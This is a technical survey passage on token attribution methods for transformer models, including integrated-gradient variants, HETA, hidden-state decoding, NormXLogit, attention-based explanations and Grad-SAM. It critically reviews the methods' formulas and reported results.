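The better of two ways of choosing anchors reduced the average distance from 0.344 to 0.227 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a dataset of short film reviews. Masking the top fifth of words then lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by 1.26, compared with 0.95 for the straight path. Sanyal and Ren report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. But staying near words correlated only weakly with finding important ones, at 0.32 on average. Anchors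 drawn at random from the whole vocabulary also did better than the straight path on DistilBERT, so the search for anchors explains only part of the gain.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that a path through real words can also change what the sentence means. Moving every word at once might turn a complaint about a film into a sentence about something else partway along the path. The sequential method moves one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, using the mask token as the baseline if the model has one. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) returned to nonlinear paths in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, with a new way of choosing points near actual words. They report better results than existing methods on almost all their measures for sentiment classification and question answering.

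In another variant, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) holds the attention weights at their values for the real text while the vectors change along the path, because this gave more plausible scores. The scores were still usually too concentrated on the most recent token, and the paper advises caution in interpreting them.

Evidence on current models is mixed, so a user can't assume that integrated gradients is more faithful than gradient × input just because it takes more computation. *GrAInS* (2025) compared plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients, and found integrated gradients the most reliable for both language models and models that also take images. In the deletion tests by Liu and colleagues, integrated gradients with 20 steps matched gradient × input on Qwen2.5. It did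 much worse on Gemma-3 1B (−0.69 against −1.56 on the long-range passages), but was the best of all methods on Gemma-3 4B for translation.

### HETA: adding curvature and masking

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, published in April 2026, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues present a method for decoder-only models that uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of all second derivatives of the target token's log-probability with respect to the embeddings.

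Their argument for it starts with the error of a gradient-only estimate. Suppose one masks some tokens and then restores them, and let Δ be the resulting change in the embeddings. If the log-probability is smooth, the gap between the actual change in log-probability and the linear estimate is

$$\text{error}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left|\Delta^{T}H(\xi)\,\Delta\right|\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert H(\xi)\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

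where ξ is some point between the masked and the full text, and the norm of *H* is its largest curvature in absolute value. Doubling the size of the change makes the bound four times as large. In the example with $x^2$, the curvature is 2 and the distance is 3, so the error is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9, as before.

Pramanik and colleagues also state a lower bound, which implies that the error can't be small if the curvature is substantial in every direction. This bound is wrong when some curvatures are positive and others negative. With curvatures of 1 and −1 and a change of 1 in each direction, their formula gives a minimum error of 1, but the two effects cancel and the actual error is 0. The upper bound holds, but it doesn't show that the errors in real models are large.

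The HETA score of token *i* for the target token at position *T* combines three quantities:

$$s_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

The curvature term $S_i$ measures how strongly the gradient at the token's embedding changes when that embedding changes. The full Hessian would be far too large to store, so the algorithm multiplies it by random vectors of plus and minus ones and averages the size of the results. As written, this estimate uses only the token's own block of the Hessian. It leaves out the blocks that describe interactions between tokens, although Pramanik and colleagues present these interactions as a reason for using curvature.

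The masking term $I_i$ compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after masking token *i*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It involves no gradient and directly captures the effect of a large change.

The gate $M_i$ follows attention from layer to layer, counting only paths that end at the target position and weighting them by the size of the value vectors they carry. The gates of all tokens sum to one. Softmax gives every earlier token a positive attention weight, so in a model with standard attention the gate rarely excludes an earlier token completely. It mostly shifts credit towards tokens with strong attention paths.

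In the experiments, β and γ were both 0.5. Suppose "not" has a gate of 0.3, a curvature of 0.2 and a masking effect of 0.8. Its score is 0.3 × (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15. If "film" has a larger gate of 0.5, the same curvature and a masking effect of only 0.1, its score is 0.075. All three quantities are non-negative, so HETA, like the gradient norm, does not show whether a token supports the output or counts against it. The formula also contains no first-order gradient, so the error bound motivates the curvature term but does not limit HETA's own error.

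Pramanik and colleagues use the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at the point (0, 0) to show how gradients fail. The gradient there is zero, and so are integrated gradients from the baseline (−1, −1), although raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would make the output positive. But the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero, so the curvature term would miss this influence too. Curvature can help with smooth functions, where regions that look flat still have some curvature.

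### HETA's results and cost

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset, LongRA, puts distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". Their main metric, Soft-NC, measures how far the output distribution shifts when they perturb the input according to the attribution scores, and higher values are better. On LongRA with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, HETA scored 10.3, integrated gradients 1.87 and the best competing method 2.05. On Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scored 9.9 and integrated gradients 0.13.

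HETA's lead nearly disappears on a conventional deletion test with the same dataset and GPT-J. HETA scored 0.60, integrated gradients 0.52, and GiLOT, another recent method for generative models, 0.59. The standard deviation between runs was up to 0.04, so the difference between HETA and GiLOT could be due to chance.

A third set of results is hard to use because the reported scores are higher than their definition allows. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 paragraphs that each join an irrelevant story passage to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They define the score as the share of attribution on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story. The shares add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1, but the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA.

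One experiment copied value vectors from a text with the relevant evidence into a text without it, then checked whether any of the five highest-scored tokens came from the evidence. The full method succeeded 86% of the time. Removing one component at a time lowered this to 77% without curvature, 73% without masking and 70% without the gate. Curvature, which the method is named after, contributed the least on this measure.

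HETA requires a lot of computation and memory. For 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens on GPT-J, the paper reports 455 seconds and 53 gigabytes of memory on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. A lighter version keeps only the 64 strongest directions of curvature and processes the text in overlapping windows of 512 tokens. It took 245 seconds and 32 gigabytes, and its deletion score fell only from 0.61 to 0.58. For Llama-3.1-70B, even the version labelled "full" computed curvature in only the last six layers.

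The reported times are probably too low for the algorithm as described. The paper also gives 455 seconds for texts of 512 tokens, half the length. Masking each token of such a text in turn takes about 500 extra passes. For 1,000 texts, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which would take an A100 nearly three hours at peak speed. Reusing the computation for the tokens before each mask would save only about half of that. Liu and colleagues computed the gradient norm of every token in one of their examples with a backward pass that took 0.027 seconds, on a smaller graphics card and with a model of about a billion parameters.

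## Hidden layers, where a position no longer stands for its own token

A gradient taken at a later layer leaves out early processing that may have little to do with the task. To support this choice, Hou and Castanon cite a survey of 150 papers on BERT, which concluded that the lower layers hold the most information about word order, the middle layers hold information about syntax, and the final layers are the most specific to the task. But the hidden state at "dull" in such a layer also contains information from "not" and "film", so crediting its whole score to "dull" may be wrong.

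### How much of a token remains at its own position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT-Base. They computed how strongly the hidden state $h_j$ at position *j* reacts to a small change in each input embedding $x_i$, and expressed the result as a share:

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_i\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_j/\partial x_k\rVert}$$

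They used 408 texts with an average of 58 tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

With 58 tokens, an equal split would give each token 1.7%, so a position's own token still stands out after the last layer. Most of the remaining influence comes from nearby tokens. The [CLS] token instead draws mainly on tokens around the boundary between the two sentences in each text, probably because BERT was trained partly to judge whether one sentence follows another.

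In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) found less mixing than earlier work had suggested. They split the output of each attention block, including its skip connection and normalization, into one vector per input position and measured each position's contribution by the length of its vector. The position's own vector dominates because of the skip connection. This is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' figures because those reflect mixing accumulated over layers. If a position kept 80% of its own content in each layer and got none of the rest back, only 7% would remain after 12 layers.

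Length is a crude measure of contribution, because two long vectors can cancel each other. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, instead measured how close each vector comes to the block's output. Let *y* be the output at one position and $t_j$ the vector that position *j* contributes. Its share is

$$c_j=\frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-t_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-t_k\rVert_1)}$$

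where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the L1 norm. Suppose "not" contributes (3, 1), "dull" (2, 0) and "film" (−2, 0), so the output is (3, 1). The shares are 2/3 for "not", 1/3 for "dull" and 0 for "film". By length, "dull" and "film" would count equally. But a share of zero for "film" is also questionable, since removing its vector would change the output as much as removing that of "dull".

The distance measure did better in a deletion test. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà combined the shares across layers and deleted the top-scored tokens from film-review sentences. BERT's probability for its predicted class fell by an average of 0.30 with the distance measure and 0.13 with vector lengths. Their method, ALTI, stops at the final hidden state and leaves out the classification head, so it gives each token the same score for "negative" as for "positive".

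### Recovering a token is not the same as measuring its influence

A token can usually still be identified from its hidden state after mixing. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from BERT's hidden states back to the input embeddings, then looked for the nearest embedding among the tokens of the same text. Even in the last layer, they found the right token 93% of the time.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a stronger result for decoder-only models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under mild assumptions about training, with probability one, two different prompts have different hidden states at their last token. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidates for each token until the computed hidden state matches the observed one. It recovered every token of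 50 ten-token prompts for each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

For attribution, this shows only that the information is present. A tiny difference between hidden states is enough to identify a token. Among 100,000 prompts, the two closest last-token states after the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart. One could therefore recover "dull" perfectly from a hidden state even if that state's effect on the output came mostly from "not".

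### Decoded Grad-CAM step by step

Hou and Castanon's method, Decoded Grad-CAM, tries to return hidden-state scores to the input tokens. It uses the language-model head, the output layer with which an encoder model predicts masked tokens during pretraining. Fine-tuning for classification normally replaces this head, but Hou and Castanon take it from the original pretrained model. The procedure has five steps:

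1. Run the text through the fine-tuned classifier and store the hidden state $h_j$ at every position *j* after a chosen layer.
2. Compute the gradient $g_j$ of the predicted class's logit at each hidden state and take the product $r_j=g_j\cdot h_j$. This is gradient × input, applied to a hidden state.
3. Pass each hidden state through the language-model head and apply softmax. This gives a probability $P_{jv}$ for every token *v* in the vocabulary.
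4. Keep only the probabilities of tokens that occur in the text.
5. Use these probabilities to redistribute the position scores: $s_v=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_j P_{jv}\,r_j\big)$.

For example, the text "not dull" might have position scores of 0.2 for "not" and 0.8 for "dull". At "not", the head might assign a probability of 0.7 to "not" and 0.1 to "dull", and at "dull", 0.3 to "not" and 0.5 to "dull". The score of "not" then rises to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and that of "dull" falls to 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.42. The remaining 0.2 goes to words outside the text. An optional threshold restricts each position to its most probable input tokens.

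The formula gives one score to each distinct token, so repeated words always get the same colour. It is unclear how negative scores should be handled, because the formula applies ReLU after summing over positions, but the published pseudocode applies it at each position. If two positions contribute 0.4 and −0.3 to a token, the formula gives 0.1 and the pseudocode gives 0.4.

A more basic problem is that Hou and Castanon interpret the probability $P_{jv}$ as the influence of token *v* on the hidden state, but the head was trained to predict which token belongs at position *j*. A hidden state can depend heavily on "not" and still decode as "dull" with near certainty. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that pretraining teaches BERT and RoBERTa to reproduce unmasked tokens that fit their context. If the head did this perfectly at the chosen layer, step 5 would return every score to its own position,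 and the method would not account for mixing at all.

### The results on RoBERTa

Hou and Castanon tested their method in 2023 on RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder model similar to BERT. They used SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and AG News, which contains news items on four topics. In their "revealing game", the text starts fully masked and the highest-scored tokens appear first. In the "hiding game", the highest-scored tokens disappear first. A good method should produce a large area under the accuracy curve for revealing and a small one for hiding.

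| Method | SST-2 revealing | SST-2 hiding | AG News revealing | AG News hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer (7 for SST-2, 6 for AG News) | 0.867 | 0.609 | 0.895 | 0.739 |
| Grad-CAM at the embeddings | 0.797 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 | 0.756 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Shapley scores | – | – | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Random scores | 0.748 | 0.770 | 0.829 | 0.841 |

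Shapley scores did best on AG News, by a wide margin in the hiding game. Computing them involves adding the tokens to an empty baseline in random order, recording how much each addition changes the prediction, and averaging over 25 orders. This takes many passes through the model, whereas Decoded Grad-CAM needs one backward pass. Decoded Grad-CAM beat LIME, which also needs many passes and scored 0.851 and 0.792.

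The SST-2 figures for integrated gradients and two other gradient methods come from a larger model, RoBERTa-large. A more accurate model tends to have larger areas in both games, which helps these three methods in the revealing game and hurts them in the hiding game. Decoded Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM at the embeddings were applied to the same model, so Decoded Grad-CAM's improvement over Grad-CAM at the embeddings is better evidence than its comparison with the other three.

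Even that improvement could come from moving to a later layer rather than from decoding. Hou and Castanon's tables contain no undecoded scores from the middle layers. Computing $r_j$ at layer 7 without steps 3 to 5 would separate the two effects.

The choice of layer also favours the method, because Hou and Castanon picked the best layers using the same tests that they report. On AG News, layer 8 scored only 0.867 and 0.782, and layer 7, which did best on SST-2, is not among the best layers they list. When they replaced Grad-CAM with a plain gradient score on AG News, decoding at layer 6 improved on the embeddings (0.891 and 0.716, against 0.883 and 0.765), but decoding at layer 7 was worse than the embeddings in both games (0.847 and 0.774). A user with a new dataset would need some way to choose the layer in advance.

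Hou and Castanon also tested whether the top tokens distinguish the classes. They added up each token's scores over all texts with the same predicted class, gave more weight to words that are rare in Wikipedia, and compared the top 50 tokens of each class. On SST-2, Decoded Grad-CAM's lists for positive and negative reviews shared no tokens. With integrated gradients, both lists included "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious". On AG News, Decoded Grad-CAM's lists for world news and sport also shared no tokens, while those from Shapley scores shared 20, including "Reuters" and "Tuesday".

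Distinct lists are weak evidence of faithfulness. A model may well use "not" for both classes, and a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words would produce distinct lists without using the model at all. Shapley scores had far more overlap than Decoded Grad-CAM, yet did much better in the hiding game. Hou and Castanon suggest that removing shared, structurally important tokens may produce unnatural inputs and so inflate the hiding results of competing methods. If so, the hiding game is also less reliable as evidence for their own method.

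### Whether the head works on earlier layers

RoBERTa's developers trained the language-model head on final hidden states only, so applying it at layer 7 assumes that layer 7 represents tokens in much the same way as the final layer does. Research on decoder-only models has examined this assumption with the logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output matrix *W* directly to an intermediate hidden state, as if the remaining layers added nothing.

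This worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that representations drift from layer to layer, and that a few coordinates with very large values can distort the output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average token probabilities from most layers differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differed by only 0.0068 bits. Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer ℓ, so that the decoded output comes as close as possible to the model's final output:

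$$\mathrm{logits}_\ell = W\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

These results don't transfer directly to RoBERTa, because Belrose and colleagues designed their lens mainly for models that normalize before each attention and feed-forward block, and RoBERTa normalizes after. Brunner and colleagues experimented on BERT, which also normalizes after each block. A map they trained to recover tokens at layer 12 was right 94% of the time at that layer and generally did better at earlier ones. The accuracy of a map trained at layer 1 fell below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A decoder for the last layer may therefore work at earlier layers too, although Brunner and colleagues searched only among the tokens of the same text, while the language-model head spreads its probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

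Fine-tuning is another source of mismatch, because the head comes from the model before fine-tuning. Hou and Castanon assume that the hidden states change little during fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues found support for this in a decoder-only model, where lenses trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna, its chat version. In BERT, Brunner and colleagues saw a marked change in the last layer after fine-tuning, probably because classification needs only [CLS] from that layer. Choosing a middle layer, as Hou and Castanon did, avoids some of this problem.

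The tuned lens's learned correction does not always help on newer models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that it made hidden states slightly harder to decode in most of the six Llama, Mistral and Gemma models tested. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found little difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens in an exploratory check with 100 prompts. Even a hidden state that decodes well may not show what drives the output. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that intervening on the components where a behaviour is most visible does not necessarily change it the most.

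Decoded Grad-CAM has another problem on decoder-only models, because the head predicts the next token. At "dull", the head may give "film" a high probability. Step 5 would then credit "film" with part of the score at "dull", even though the mask prevents that position from using later tokens. In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that intermediate states almost never decoded to the input token. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, which are also decoder-only, the top decoded token was often the input token in more than half the layers. The same redistribution rule would therefore work differently in different models.

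For each word in Claude's vocabulary, Anthropic uses its Jacobian lens to look for the internal activity that makes Claude more likely to say that word at some later point. This can reveal what Claude might talk about, but not which input tokens produced that activity. The LessWrong post *J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the method on a small model.

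A matrix of measured contributions, such as Brunner and colleagues' shares, would be a more direct replacement for the head's probabilities. It could divide each position's score among the tokens that influenced it. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a language model's output for a given input can be written as a linear function of the input embeddings, and that the same analysis works layer by layer, though the mapping has to be recomputed for every text. Ordinary backpropagation also redistributes scores, but carrying it down to the embeddings gives gradient × input again and includes the early layers that Hou and Castanon wanted to leave out.

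### NormXLogit: applying the classification head to every token

Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar (2024), in *NormXLogit*, also use an output head to score tokens, but without gradients. Their method works on decoder-only models as well as encoders. It applies the classification head to the final hidden state of every token, takes the logit of the predicted class, and multiplies it by the length of the token's input embedding:

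$$s_i=\lVert e_i\rVert_2\;\mathrm{logit}^c(h_i)$$

The length of a word's embedding is a measure of how informative the word is, since rarer words tend to have longer embeddings. If the head gives "dull" a logit of 2 and "a" a logit of 0.5, and their embeddings have lengths of 1.5 and 1, their scores are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the method on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, fine-tuned on SST-2. They deleted increasing shares of the top-scored tokens and averaged the drop in the predicted class's probability, so a larger average drop is better.

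| Method | Average drop |
|---|---|
| NormXLogit | 0.341 |
| Logit alone | 0.341 |
| Embedding length alone | 0.299 |
| Random scores | 0.256 |
| Gradient × input | 0.236 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.220 |
| Gradient norm | 0.216 |

All three gradient methods did worse than random scores. This may be partly because Abbasi and colleagues reduced each gradient result to its L1 norm, which removes the sign, while NormXLogit keeps it. Embedding length also beat the gradient methods, although it doesn't depend on the rest of the text or on the predicted class. Evidently, a method can score well on a deletion test just by picking out rare words.

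Multiplying the logit by the embedding length did not improve on the logit alone in this test. It made the result for Llama 2 worse on STS-B, a sentence-similarity task where Abbasi and colleagues used the distance from the model's prediction instead of a logit. On BERT with SST-2, NormXLogit scored 0.423, better than integrated gradients at 0.367 but well below DecompX at 0.574. DecompX traces each token's contribution through BERT's layers and its classification head.

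The heatmaps also need a different interpretation in a decoder-only model. The classifier's prediction comes from the last token, and the hidden state at "dull" depends only on "not a dull", so the logit at "dull" is the one the model would give if the text ended there. In a review that begins with praise and ends with "but I hated it", the word "but" could get a high score for "positive" just because everything before it was positive. The change in the logit from one token to the next may therefore be a better measure of a word's effect than the logit itself.

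## Weighting attention maps by their gradients

An attention map is the obvious place to look for what one token contributes to another position. The model already computes it, its weights are never negative, and each row sums to one, so a row looks like a list of percentages. Before transformers, when many text classifiers had a single attention layer, researchers often coloured each word by its attention weight and presented the result as an explanation. Studies criticised this practice in 2019, and one of them also tried multiplying each weight by its gradient. This product later became the basis of Grad-SAM, a method for BERT.

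### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither was consistently true. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradient scores was about 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, it was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the disagreement by mixing information from different words before the attention layer.

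"Attention is not Explanation" replaced the attention weights in trained models. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste", but a different set that highlighted "was" gave the same output, 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. Exceptions included recognizing diabetes in hospital notes, where changing the weights did change positive predictions, probably because a few words reveal the diagnosis.

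Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, which may already contain information from several words. They removed vectors by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest to sum to one, then counted how many removals it took to change the predicted class. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually didn't change the class. Ranking vectors by the gradient with respect to their attention weights worked better. In all 16 models that mixed in context before the attention layer, at least 1.6 times as many texts needed fewer removals with the gradient ranking as with the attention ranking. Ranking by the product of the weight and the gradient often reduced the number of removals slightly further.

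In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to replacing the attention weights. A model learns these weights together with its other parameters, so replacing them by hand for one text at a time doesn't show that a trained model could work that way. They also pointed out that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

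Wiegreffe and Pinter's own experiments gave both sides some support. On two news datasets, models with equal weights on all words did almost as well as models with learned attention, so those datasets could not settle the question. On IMDB, they successfully trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words. But weights from this kind of copying model worked poorly when they were used to guide a simple network that sees each word without context. The network's F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, was 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the copying model's weights. The original weights had evidently captured something about which words matter.

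Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. The usual goal is to tell a model's developer which input words mattered, and gradient methods are designed to do this. They follow the whole computation from the embeddings to the output with only one extra backward pass, whereas attention weights describe a single step. Bastings and Filippova grant that attention may serve other goals, such as helping people finish a task faster, and that a list of token scores can never fully explain a prediction.

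Most of this evidence comes from models with one attention layer, and Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention may behave differently. Results on recent language models still give reason for caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why a model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. When the model was strongly inclined to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 if it disobeyed and 0.012 if it obeyed, so these averages could not distinguish the two outcomes.

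### What the gradient adds

In one attention head, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position *i* puts on token *j*, and $v_j$ the value vector of token *j*. The head's output at position *i* is

$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Write $u_i$ for the gradient of the logit *y* with respect to this output. Raising $A_{ij}$ by a small amount adds that amount of $v_j$ to $o_i$, so the gradient at the attention weight is

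$$G_{ij} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} = u_i\cdot v_j$$

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same expression for the training loss instead of a logit. Multiplying by the attention weight gives

$$A_{ij}\,G_{ij} = u_i\cdot(A_{ij}\,v_j)$$

The term in brackets is exactly what token *j* adds to the head's output at position *i*. The product is therefore gradient × input for that piece of the output, and it estimates what token *j* contributes to the logit through position *i*. Unlike the attention weight, it accounts for the length and direction of the value vector and for how the rest of the network responds to it.

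Suppose a model labels "oddly charming mess" as positive. One head updates [CLS] with attention weights of 0.7 for "oddly", 0.2 for "charming" and 0.1 for "mess". Attention to special tokens is left out. The value vectors for the three words are (0, 0.1), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 1), in the same order, and the gradient at the head's output is (2, 1).

| | oddly | charming | mess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
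| Gradient at the weight | 0.1 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.07 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Attention × average gradient | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Raw attention ranks "oddly" first, although that token's value vector barely affects the logit. The product of attention and its gradient ranks "charming" first and shows that "mess" counts against the label.

The last row follows Grad-CAM more closely. Wall and colleagues average the gradients first in their formulas for attention maps, which here gives the whole row a single weight of 0.37. Within one head, this doesn't change the ranking unless the average is negative, in which case it reverses it. The only other way averaged gradients can change the ranking is by giving some heads more weight than others.

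The products also add up in useful ways. The three in the example sum to 0.37, which is gradient × input for the head's whole output at [CLS]. The products thus divide a position's score among the tokens that supplied it, which the decoding step in Decoded Grad-CAM could not do reliably. Adding up the products for one token over all positions gives gradient × input at that token's value vector:

$$\sum_i A_{ij}\,G_{ij} = v_j\cdot\sum_i A_{ij}\,u_i = v_j\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j}$$

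A program can therefore compute this total from the value vectors alone, which is convenient because fast implementations of attention often don't store the full maps.

### What the estimate leaves out

Like other scores based on a local gradient, attention × gradient assumes that the logit responds linearly, so the estimate can be wrong if removing a token's contribution would change how later layers behave.

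It also treats every attention weight as free to change by itself. In reality, softmax makes each row sum to one, so a higher weight on "oddly" means lower weights on the other words. Agarwal and colleagues derive the gradient at the score $s_{ij}$, the number that goes into the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\Big(G_{ij}-\sum_k A_{ik}\,G_{ik}\Big)$$

The formula compares each token's gradient with the attention-weighted average of its row, which is 0.37 in the example. The results are −0.19 for "oddly", 0.33 for "charming" and −0.14 for "mess". *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that these results always sum to zero.

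"Oddly" has changed sign because, although it adds a little to the logit, it takes up attention that would raise the logit more if it went to "charming". Removing "oddly" and rescaling the other two weights to 0.67 and 0.33, the procedure Serrano and Smith used in their tests, raises the head's contribution from 0.37 to 1.0. Attention × gradient predicts a fall of 0.07. Which number is right depends on whether one wants to know what a token supplied or what would happen without it.

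The third omission is a token's influence on the attention weights themselves, through its key when other positions attend to it and through its query when its own position is updated. For example, the word "not" might matter mainly because it makes another position attend to "dull", but the product at that head would assign attribution only to "dull". Gradient × input at the embeddings includes these effects. Jain and Wallace deliberately held the attention weights fixed when computing their gradient scores, so those scores leave the effects out.

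### Grad-SAM

Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021), in *Grad-SAM*, applied the product to every attention map in a fine-tuned BERT model, but set negative gradients to zero first. With *L* layers, *M* heads per layer and *N* tokens, the score of token *j* is

$$s_j=\frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,m,i}A^{lm}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(G^{lm}_{ij}\big)$$

The sum runs over every layer *l*, head *m* and position *i*, so in BERT-base the score averages over 144 maps. A token scores highly if other positions attend to it and if more attention to it would raise the logit. Barkan and colleagues give [CLS], [SEP] and the padding token a score of minus infinity, so they never rank among the top tokens. This makes the heatmap easier to read but hides how much of the total score these tokens would have received.

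The formula above adds up the attention a token receives, which matches Barkan and colleagues' description in words, but their notation is ambiguous. If their attention matrix has the usual layout, with one row per updated token, their sum measures how much a token draws on others. Without gradient weighting, every token would then get the same score, because each row sums to one. Anyone reimplementing the method should check the direction of the sum.

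For tasks with two classes, Barkan and colleagues use a model with a single logit, which is high for one class and low for the other. A word that supports the class with the low logit has a negative gradient, so ReLU would remove it. To explain that class, one has to reverse the sign of the logit first, a step the paper does not mention.

Each map receives the same weight, and the value vectors in later layers already contain information from other tokens. Other methods carry scores back through the layers or, like AttCAT, combine attention with gradients at the hidden states.

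### What clipping gains and what it discards

Barkan and colleagues set negative gradients to zero because they found many attention weights close to zero with negative gradients. In a review of 200 tokens, each token has 28,800 entries across the 144 maps. If one entry contributes 0.4 and a thousand others contribute −0.0005 each, the total is −0.1, and the token's rank no longer reflects the one strong contribution. Clipping removes the negative contributions, so the total is 0.4.

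The evaluation measured F1 with only the top-ranked tokens kept and the rest masked. The share of tokens kept was 30% on IMDB and 20% on the other three datasets: SST (sentences from film reviews), AG News (news topics) and MultiRC (questions about a passage).

| Score | SST | AG News | IMDB | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no masking | 0.904 | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.682 |
| Attention alone | 0.801 | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.632 |
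| Gradient alone | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.715 | 0.634 |
| Clipped gradient alone | 0.819 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.657 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.743 | 0.636 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.823 | 0.921 | 0.949 | 0.662 |

On IMDB, Grad-SAM's F1 was 0.949 with clipping and 0.743 without it. Clipping accounts for nearly all of Grad-SAM's advantage, since clipped gradients alone reached 0.946. Multiplying them by attention raised F1 by at most 0.01 on any dataset. Multiplying attention by unclipped gradients did worse than attention alone on AG News and IMDB.

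Barkan and colleagues also ran a deletion test, in which they masked the top 20% and measured the fall in accuracy. Clipping mattered much less in this test on IMDB, where accuracy fell by 0.065 with Grad-SAM and by 0.052 with the unclipped product. Long reviews usually repeat their verdict, so enough evidence may remain after either deletion. They write that Grad-SAM outperformed the other methods in this test, but their table shows that accuracy on AG News fell more with attention from [CLS] (0.177) than with Grad-SAM (0.140).

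Another weakness of the AG News results is that Grad-SAM explained the logit of the correct class rather than the predicted one. It therefore selected tokens that favour the correct class even in texts the model had misclassified. This can raise F1 when only those tokens remain, an advantage that attention alone lacks because it does not use the correct label.

Clipping discards evidence against the class. In the earlier example, "mess" would go from −0.10 to zero. Clipping also happens before the sum over heads, so it overstates the net contribution of a token that supports the class through some heads and counts against it through others. A test that keeps the top tokens and checks whether the model still gives the right label favors clipping, because it doesn't require the opposing evidence. That evidence may be the most important part for someone who wants to know why a model was uncertain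 or why it rejected an alternative. If the model has a separate logit for each class, one can at least draw a second heatmap for the competing class.

Some negative gradients may not reflect opposing evidence. If all the value vectors in a head share a component that lowers the logit, that component reduces every gradient in a row by the same amount, even though moving attention between tokens would not change its effect. Subtracting the row's attention-weighted average gradient, as in the softmax formula, would remove this shared part and keep the differences between tokens. Barkan and colleagues did not include this variant in their comparison.

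### Learning which heads to trust

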